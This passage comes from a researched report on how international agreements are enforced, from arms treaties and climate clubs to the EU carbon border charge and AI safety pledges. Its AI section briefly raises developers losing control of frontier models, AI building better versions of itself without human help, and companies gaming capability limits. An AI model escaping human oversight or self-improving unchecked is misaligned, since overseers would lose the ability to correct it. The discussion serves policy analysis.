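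The treaty as a whole has done better than these cases suggest. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The selection problem applies here too, since many members never wanted the bomb and others relied on American protection. Still, inspections let neighbours such as Brazil and Argentina see that neither was building a bomb.

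### An arms treaty with no judge

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads from 2018. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year on each side's territory. The two governments also exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The treaty had no penalties, and neither country would have accepted a court's authority over its nuclear forces. Each complied mainly because the other could respond to a violation by expanding its own arsenal.

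Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after the United States had begun arming Ukraine. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States responded by withholding its data, though both sides said they would respect the limits on warheads. The US response punished Russia, but with both sides withholding data, each knew less about the other's arsenal. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Trump called for a new treaty instead. No binding limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals replaced it.

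### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans its nearly 190 member countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, only a support office with a handful of staff. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators.

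The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors. Around the time it signed, it began vastly expanding its biological weapons programme, much of it disguised as civilian drug research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove them wrong.

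In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The following year the United States accused it of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, but couldn't prove it. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. Like the scientists who found the CFC-11, they used the wind to trace a breach, but their evidence came fifteen years after the leak.

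By then the programme had become public for other reasons. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The Soviet Union had broken the convention throughout its membership without facing a formal penalty.

### Conditions for enforcement

| Agreement | How others find a breach | What a breach can cost | When a powerful state was at fault |
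| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol | Yearly reports and air measurements | Aid, or trade in the chemicals | Russia got aid with conditions; China's emissions fell without a formal finding |
| WTO | Exporters complain | Tariffs matching the lost trade | The US paid Brazil; since 2019 it has avoided rulings by appealing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections and intelligence | UN sanctions, if no permanent member objects | Five nuclear powers can veto action against themselves or their friends |
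| New START | Mutual inspections, data and satellites | The other side stops complying | Russia suspended it and the US withheld data |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No system of its own | A complaint to the Security Council | The Soviet programme continued until the state collapsed |

Enforcement worked best where other countries could detect a breach without relying on the government responsible, as they could with CFC-11 in the air or lost cotton sales. It also helped if the penalty was easy to impose. A Brazilian tariff or a ban on buying CFCs didn't require every country to make a sacrifice, or a vote that the accused country could block. The burden of complying also has to be bearable, as it was for replacing CFCs, but the North Korean government didn't see giving up nuclear weapons that way.

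Even under good conditions, powerful states were treated more gently. Russia received money and the United States gained time, while the Montreal Protocol's harshest measure was used against North Korea. None of these agreements forced a major power to give up something it considered vital, and the United States disabled the WTO's appeal court by refusing to agree to new judges.

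## Could trade penalties make climate pledges enforceable?

A country that won't cut its emissions still wants to sell its goods abroad, which gives other countries some power over it. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the American economist William Nordhaus proposed using this power to stop free riding. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making some products, but it doesn't punish countries for missing their pledges. The United States has instead threatened trade penalties to stop a climate agreement.

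### Nordhaus's climate club

Club members would adopt a common minimum price on carbon dioxide, such as $25 a tonne, through a tax, tradable permits or both. They would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. As in the ten-country example, the tariff works if it costs an outsider more than the outsider saves by free riding.

Nordhaus tested the idea on a model of 15 regions, some of them single countries such as China and India. Each region's choices depend only on its own income, after counting the cost of cutting emissions, the damage from warming and the effect of tariffs. A program starts with a set of club members, then repeatedly picks a random group of regions and switches them in or out of the club if every region in the group would gain. It stops when it can find no group that would gain from switching.

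In the model, countries gain by charging modest tariffs because foreign sellers have to lower their prices to stay in the market. Members therefore profit from punishing outsiders and don't have to settle who will pay for enforcement.

When all other rich countries have joined at a carbon price of $25, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there is no tariff. A 4 per cent tariff on outsiders makes it $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Most of that change is the $36.7 billion it gains from taxing the remaining outsiders, and the other $15.6 billion is trade losses it avoids. The gain from taxing outsiders would shrink as more of them joined.

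The model covers four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 per cent. These are some of the results:

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
| $12.50 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with members coming and going |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with members coming and going |
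| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

The club fails at $100 a tonne because a higher target price makes joining much more expensive but leaves the tariff on non-members unchanged. On its own, a large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would set a carbon price of $2.50 when global damage is $25 a tonne, and $10 when it is $100. Joining would raise its price by $22.50 in the first case and $90 in the second, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. At medium tariff rates, so few regions join the $100 club that the global average carbon price is lower than with a $50 target.

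The club is most reliable for cuts well short of what the Paris Agreement's temperature goal requires, which is a serious limit. With every region in the club, a carbon price of $25 cuts emissions by 18 per cent from what they would otherwise have been, $50 by 36 per cent and $100 by 72 per cent. The results for $50 and $100 depend heavily on how much it costs to cut emissions, so the sharp fall in the price of clean technology since 2015 should help.

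The model also assumes that countries outside the club don't retaliate. Nordhaus suggests amending international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the countries most likely to face them would have little reason to agree. He presents the club as an extended example rather than a draft treaty, and warns that it could damage the open trading system that governments spent decades building.

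### Taxing a country or taxing its carbon

Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus rejected that approach because most emissions do not come from making exports. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, for example, so a border charge on the carbon in electricity would give it almost no reason to close coal-fired power stations. A tariff on all its exports would put pressure on the whole economy. He calculated that the United States would do $16 billion of damage a year to other countries by staying out of a $25 club, and that a 2 per cent tariff imposed by all the others would cost it $10 billion.

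A uniform tariff, however, would penalise a solar-powered factory in a non-member country as heavily as a coal-powered one, and factory owners could avoid it only by persuading their government to join. Under a carbon charge, owners would pay less if they used cleaner energy. A carbon charge is also easier to defend under trade rules, because a government can argue that it is charging foreign companies what its own companies already pay.

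### What a tonne of steel owes the European Union

The EU chose a carbon charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Its stated aim is to stop companies from moving production to countries with weaker climate rules. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The EU imported $114 billion worth of these goods a year between 2022 and 2024, according to *Navigating the European Union’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Riddell and Bonnet, 2026).

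From October 2023, importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. Since 1 January 2026 they have also owed money for those emissions, but nobody has paid yet. They will pay by buying certificates, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. According to *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026), sales begin on 1 February 2027, and importers must declare their 2026 emissions by 30 September that year.

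The price of a certificate follows the price of permits in the EU's emissions trading system. European steelmakers still get many of their permits free, so importers get a matching deduction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) bases this deduction on a benchmark for each product. The benchmark for hot-rolled steel coil from a blast furnace is 1.370 tonnes of emissions per tonne of coil. In 2026 the importer can deduct 97.5 per cent of the benchmark, according to an official example in the WTO Center's *How will free allocation be accounted for*.

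Suppose that making a tonne of coil releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that the coil arrived in the third quarter of 2026, when a certificate cost €82.32 according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*:

| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Emissions from making the steel | 2.000 tonnes |
| Deduction (1.370 × 0.975) | 1.336 tonnes |
| Emissions to pay for | 0.664 tonnes |
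| Charge (0.664 × €82.32) | about €55 |

This leaves out some details, such as a correction the EU can make to the number of free permits. The deduction shrinks each year and disappears in 2034, when an importer would owe about €165 on the same tonne of steel at the 2026 price.

An importer that can't supply verified emissions data must use a default value, which the EU deliberately sets high. EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM benchmarks show high costs on defaults* calculated a charge of about €220 a tonne for Indian coil, using draft values that the EU has since revised. EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* reported that Indian coil was selling in Italy for about €430 a tonne in December 2025, so a charge that size would raise the price by about half. This gives steelmakers a strong reason to measure their emissions, whatever their governments think of the scheme.

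The charge doesn't enforce the Paris Agreement. An American steelmaker owes as much now as it would if the United States had stayed in the agreement, and a country that meets its climate pledge gets no discount for doing so. A company can also cut its bill without cutting emissions, by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

### Have other countries started charging for carbon?

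Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of production, although the rules for calculating the deduction were still in draft in mid-2026. The deduction gives other governments a reason to introduce their own carbon price even if they care little about the climate. If an exporter would have to pay €55 either way, a domestic carbon price lets its own government collect the money.

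Many governments have moved towards pricing carbon since the EU announced its plan for a border charge in December 2019. China opened a national carbon market for power stations in 2021 and extended it to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Indonesia started a market in 2023, and Taiwan began charging large emitters in 2025. Brazil passed a law in 2024 to create a carbon market, and Turkey did the same in 2025. Vietnam began a pilot scheme in 2025, and India has set emissions targets for several industries as the basis for trading. Britain will introduce its own border charge in 2027, which will cost importers much less than the EU's, according to Silva (2026) in *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*.

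The EU can't take credit for all of this. China began testing regional carbon markets in 2013, and Japan, which made its trading scheme compulsory in 2026, sells relatively little steel to Europe. The case for EU influence is strongest in Turkey, which sends about two-fifths of its exports to the EU and whose officials openly discussed the border charge while preparing the law. Economists can model how much other countries would gain by responding to the charge with a carbon price of their own, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of how many adopted one because of it.

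A carbon price can also be too low to change much. In 2025 a Chinese permit cost roughly a tenth as much as a European one. A low carbon price reduces the EU's border charge only slightly, so exporting countries still face pressure to raise their price. But that pressure is limited to the few industries the charge covers. Vietnam sends about 20 per cent of its steel exports to the EU, yet the charge covers only 0.7 per cent of all its exports, according to Riddell and Bonnet.

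### India's objections and the EU's reply

India has been one of the charge's most persistent critics. It argues that rich countries caused most of the warming so far, and that the Paris Agreement lets each country decide how fast to cut emissions. In its view, the EU is using its market to impose a European carbon price on much poorer countries, while keeping the revenue. Riddell and Bonnet estimate that for Vietnamese flat-rolled steel without verified emissions data, the charge is equivalent to a tariff of 12 to 22 per cent. Large companies can afford to hire accredited inspectors to verify their data and reduce the charge, but small ones may struggle to.

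The legal objection is that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid members from treating similar products differently because of where they come from. India and others argue that a tonne of steel is the same product however it was made. Russia opened a case at the WTO in May 2025.

The EU replies that the charge depends on a product's emissions, not where it was made, and that EU producers pay the same price for their own emissions. The European Commission states that free permits and border charges together should never favour European goods. Trade rules also allow exceptions for conserving natural resources, as long as countries don't use them as disguised protection. On fairness, the EU points out that other governments can keep the revenue by pricing carbon at home, and that it gives poorer countries money and technical help.

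The EU's legal case is plausible, but no WTO panel appears to have ruled on it. Even a defeat might have little effect, because the EU could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case. The EU's answer on fairness is weaker. A poor country can keep the revenue only by taxing its own exporters, and the EU has given the poorest countries no general exemption.

The argument has spread to the climate negotiations. Sources in the Turkish presidency of the 2026 conference told Hürriyet Daily News that the EU had objected to the Antalya Pact's provisions on trade. The EU also publicly criticised the pact as too weak on fossil fuels.

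The EU has been more accommodating to the United States. In August 2025, while European exporters were facing new American tariffs, the EU promised in a joint statement on trade to work on "additional flexibilities" in the border charge. India got no exemption in its January 2026 trade deal with the EU, only an assurance that it would receive any flexibility the EU gave to others.

### The plan to charge ships

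Shipping produces nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates it, has a plan for a worldwide fuel standard that would tighten over time. Ships that exceeded it would pay for each excess tonne of emissions, and the money would fund rewards for cleaner ships and help for vulnerable countries. The rules would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027*.

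The plan would be easier to enforce than a national climate pledge because port inspectors can check a ship's papers and detain it, as they did with oil tankers. It also didn't need every government's consent, because the IMO can decide by vote. In April 2025, 63 countries voted to approve the draft.

The United States opposed the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework. Before the vote on final adoption in October 2025, the US threatened supporters with tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), and with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to HeadTopics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year*. President Trump called the plan a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". Governments then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

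The threats were probably not the only reason. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own objections, and so did Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries. Supporters also feared a narrow victory, because countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing. But many governments that had not declared a position voted for the delay after seeing how they might be penalized for supporting the plan.

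In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the plan, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework*. Other governments kept it under discussion. At talks in September, observers estimated that at least two-thirds of countries favoured a central system for pricing emissions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*. But the IMO did not hold the vote planned for 4 December. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that it postponed adoption until October 2027 and may consider a weaker alternative. Since the rules take effect 16 months after adoption, they could not start before early 2029. A large ship lasts about 25 years, so ships being ordered now may still be burning oil in the 2050s.

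The United States used much the same tool that Nordhaus proposed for a climate club, but to keep countries out of an agreement. A small country would bear the full cost of an American tariff but share the benefit of cleaner shipping with the whole world, so it had good reason to give way even if it wanted the plan to pass. Trade penalties give the most power to countries with large markets, whether they support an agreement or oppose it. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, has no such market, and its transport minister said after the latest delay that it was prepared to go to the International Court of Justice instead.

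## What have governments and companies promised on AI safety, and have they kept it?

Governments have made several agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), most of them since 2023. Nearly all are political declarations or voluntary promises by companies, and the main treaty had not taken effect by March 2026. Many of the agreements concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and developers might lose control of them.

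### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that AI systems are used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU and 18 countries have signed it, including Canada, Japan and Uruguay from outside Europe. None had ratified it by March 2026, so it was not legally in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect at least three months after the fifth.

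The convention leaves out much of what worries people about frontier AI. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to national security work. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore probably train a powerful new model without coming under the convention. Each government decides whether to apply the rules directly to private companies or use "other appropriate measures". Parties report on what they have done and settle disputes by negotiation, and there is no penalty for a breach.

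The EU's AI Act is much stricter. It applies directly to companies, including foreign ones whose systems affect people in the EU, and the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But EU members had already agreed to share a lawmaker and a court, which most countries would refuse to do.

### What the UN's two new bodies have produced

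The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any one country. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much as the Paris Agreement's expert reviewers may not judge whether a country's target is good enough. Neither body may deal with military AI. The resolution requires so little of governments that it is hard to see how a government could break it.

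The United States still voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, and 117 countries voted in favour.

The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The only formal result was a summary by the meeting's two chairs, who saw "emerging convergence" on four points, none of which limits what a developer may build. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points: AI has great promise as well as risks, poorer countries need more computing power and skills, developers and governments must protect human rights and children, and nobody can govern AI alone.

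The next meeting is in New York in May 2027. Its chairs must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The General Assembly will then consider whether the two bodies should continue.

In the preliminary report it presented in Geneva, the panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous AI and concluded that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. It also found that dozens of tools for building ethics and human rights into AI are in use, but they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. A fuller report is due in 2027.

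### Four summits and their declarations

Governments have held AI summits outside the UN. The summit declarations are not legally binding, and neither are the earlier AI principles from the OECD in 2019 and from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, in 2021.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | What they promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To work together on the risks of frontier AI |
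| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To propose common thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | To spread the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation |

The number of signatories has grown while the promises have moved away from safety. This is consistent with governments signing more readily when they have to promise less, although the totals aren't strictly comparable because Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley Park. In Paris, the British government complained that the declaration was too vague on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation.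 A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, while its representative, Michael Kratsios, said that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

Some promises were specific enough to check. At Bletchley Park, governments agreed to commission a scientific report on AI safety, and they did. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), had more than 100 expert contributors and advisers nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. This promise was easy to keep because a report costs little and restricts nobody.

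Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also agreed at Bletchley Park to "deepen access" to their models so that governments could test them before release, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had yet to give Britain's testing institute the access it expected. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. But a company could still decline testing, or release its model before the testers had finished.

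The most important promise from the Seoul AI summit was that governments would define thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions. They said they would have proposals ready to discuss before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and governments have not agreed on any since.

The United States and China have also reached a narrower understanding on military AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. President Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding on nuclear weapons two years earlier. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also haven't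 settled which decisions count as major.

### The companies' promises in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't do so. These promises are demanding, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it.

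In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the research organisation METR found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. One of the 12, Elon Musk's xAI, had published only a draft. xAI then missed its own deadline for the final version, which it published in August. METR's list did not include Zhipu or the French company Mistral.

Later in 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the other frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no point at which the company would stop development. The criteria were stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, but it does show that a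 company could do little and still claim to have kept them.

A framework is also useful only if the company follows it. Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published safety information on it only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which include being open about how it assesses risk. Google replied that it was honouring its public promises. The dispute ended there because there was no agreed deadline for publishing the information and nobody to rule on whether Google had broken its commitments.

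In its original 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *TIME* that it made little sense to be bound alone while competitors raced ahead. A country in the ten-country example would reason the same way about cutting its emissions alone. Companies write their own pledges, as parties to the Paris Agreement do, but those parties are supposed to make each new pledge stronger than the last.

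Some of these voluntary promises have become law. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. A $1 million fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, but a public finding that it broke the law might do more damage.

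### Scoring the pledges to the White House

The most detailed study of whether companies kept their promises covers eight earlier commitments that 15 companies made to President Biden's White House in 2023. Apple made the same commitments in 2024. The commitments included having testers try to make the companies' models misbehave, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

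Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

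The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, but it had signed a year later than most of the others.

| Promise | Average score or share of companies that met it |
| --- | --- |
| Report what their models can do | 100% |
| Label AI-made sound and images (4 questions) | 92% |
| Reward outsiders for finding flaws (2 questions) | 34% |
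| Protect model weights (3 questions) | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

Companies did best on promises that took no extra effort. For example, any company that sells a model will advertise what it can do. The score for labelling is high partly because the eight companies whose models don't produce sound or images got full marks for it. Without those points, the overall average would be about 50 per cent.

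A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies had not agreed to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights, but companies have good reasons not to describe how they do this. Some of these companies also barely develop models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. Some scores, however, were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

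The study also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and her colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the promises. This is the selection problem again, and to get around it researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and her colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they have done to meet a new commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

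There seems to be no comparable score of the White House pledges for 2026. The lack of measurement appears to extend beyond those pledges, since the UN panel complained that hardly anyone measures whether such tools work.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" when they meet there on 27 and 28 November that year. The immediate reason was a letter from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. One concern is that AI systems could soon build better versions of themselves with little or no human help.

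10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third would improve on the Seoul commitments, which left companies to assess themselves. But the announcement doesn't say who would choose the experts, whether a company could refuse them, or what would happen if they found a problem. So far Burnham has only asked companies to cooperate, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami later in December.

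The United States is the proposal's biggest obstacle. In September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). President Trump wrote the same month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). The new understanding with China suggests that he will accept some limits, at least on military AI and if no inspectors are involved.

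British officials are considering something closer to a "coalition of the willing", according to a Politico analysis relayed by enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Few people know what form the compact would take, and Britain will probably begin with private talks rather than push seriously for it in Miami. A smaller group could agree on stricter rules. But the UN panel found that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent, so an agreement without them would leave out most frontier AI.

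The companies have been more supportive, at least of general principles. On 4 December executives from six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, attended a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles backs. One principle is that developers and users of AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles aren't meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and proposed laws on testing, independent evaluation and the pace of frontier development, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports.

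### Should AI companies agree on their own limits?

On the same day as Burnham's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

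The limits would need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the right next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity usually goes with greater ability, and companies could compare their scores if they all used the same text.

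Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that the limits would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. A model trained this way can become much better at tasks such as breaking into computers without becoming better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within its limit while its models became more dangerous.

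The negotiators who limited naval tonnage in the 1920s faced a similar difficulty, since a navy could add better guns and aircraft without adding weight. Kaplan's objections are persuasive against using perplexity alone but weaker against using it with other tests. A flawed common measure might still be better than letting each company choose its own. OpenAI and Anthropic are also competitors, so each has some reason to prefer a measure that slows the other down.

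The reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause would apply even if the measure were perfect. A company that stopped at a limit would lose customers to any rival that kept going, and an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

### How AI promises compare with pledge and review

| Arrangement | Who sets the target | Who checks | What a breach costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
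| Paris Agreement | Each government | Experts and other governments, within narrow limits | Exposure, and sometimes a case in a national court |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | Governments together | A conference of the parties, using their own reports | No penalty |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Summit declarations | Governments together, in general terms | No official body | Perhaps some embarrassment |
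| Seoul commitments | Each company | Outside researchers, mostly using what companies publish | Bad publicity, or a fine where a law also applies |
| Manchester Compact, as proposed | G20 governments together | Independent experts | Not stated |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Companies together | Unclear | Unclear |

The Seoul commitments come closest to pledge and review, but they involve much less review. When governments failed to file new climate plans, the Paris Agreement's committee opened 171 cases and wrote to the governments concerned. When eight AI companies appeared to have missed their deadline, no official body was responsible for doing the same. Climate reports also follow common rules, so outsiders can compare countries, whereas each company decides what its framework contains.

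AI promises also lack a shared goal against which their combined effect could be measured. Because governments agreed on a temperature limit, UNEP can calculate that national climate pledges fall 16 billion tonnes short of the emissions cuts needed to meet it. Nobody can do the same for the companies' safety frameworks, because governments never agreed on the risk thresholds they promised in Seoul to develop.

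## Could an agreement on AI safety be enforced better than climate pledges?

A pessimist could argue that governments would break an agreement on AI, since they are already missing most of the climate and development goals they set in 2015. Those were relatively easy promises, because each government chose its own targets and faced no penalty for missing them. A country could gain much more by breaking an AI agreement than by burning extra coal, perhaps a lasting military or economic lead.

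Optimists argue that countries would be more likely to keep an AI safety agreement than their climate pledges. Only a few countries and companies can build frontier AI, and they depend on advanced chips from a handful of suppliers. A country that emits carbon dioxide suffers only a small share of the damage, but one that lost control of a dangerous AI system might suffer as much as anyone else, so countries would have a reason to hold back even if nobody could punish them.

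Most of the climate shortfall consists of cuts that no country pledged, and most of the governments furthest behind on health and poverty goals lack money or control over their territory. Neither problem would stop the United States or China from ordering a few companies not to train larger models. Pessimists about an AI agreement treat these missed goals as broken promises, but the climate record gives them a better reason for doubt, because it suggests that governments would agree on a limit too loose to matter. Optimists assume that governments agree on the danger and could catch violations in time.

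### Few leaders, many followers

An agreement between just the United States and China would cover most frontier AI, whereas nearly 200 governments negotiate on climate. Treaties with few members also seemed to do better in the review by Hoffman and his colleagues. Still, New START had only two members, and both stopped sharing data about three years before it expired.

Finke assumes that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, based on an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI. Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of many of their best models, so freely available models probably trail the frontier by roughly seven months too. A treaty could forbid companies to publish stronger models, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

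The number of actors an agreement must cover depends on what it tries to prevent. Perhaps a dozen companies can train the largest models, but thousands of organisations can run or adapt a downloaded one. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) compare AI with climate change and expect AI to pose extra difficulties, partly because its developers are more diverse and compete more directly.

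### When would a country gain by cheating?

Suppose two rival countries are deciding whether to build a very powerful AI system. If only one builds it, that country gains a lead worth 20 and its rival loses 20. If both build, neither gains a lead. If either or both build, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 500, an average loss of 50 each. The table shows what one country can expect at that level of risk and at a 1 per cent risk. All the numbers are invented.

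| Risk of catastrophe | The country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival builds |
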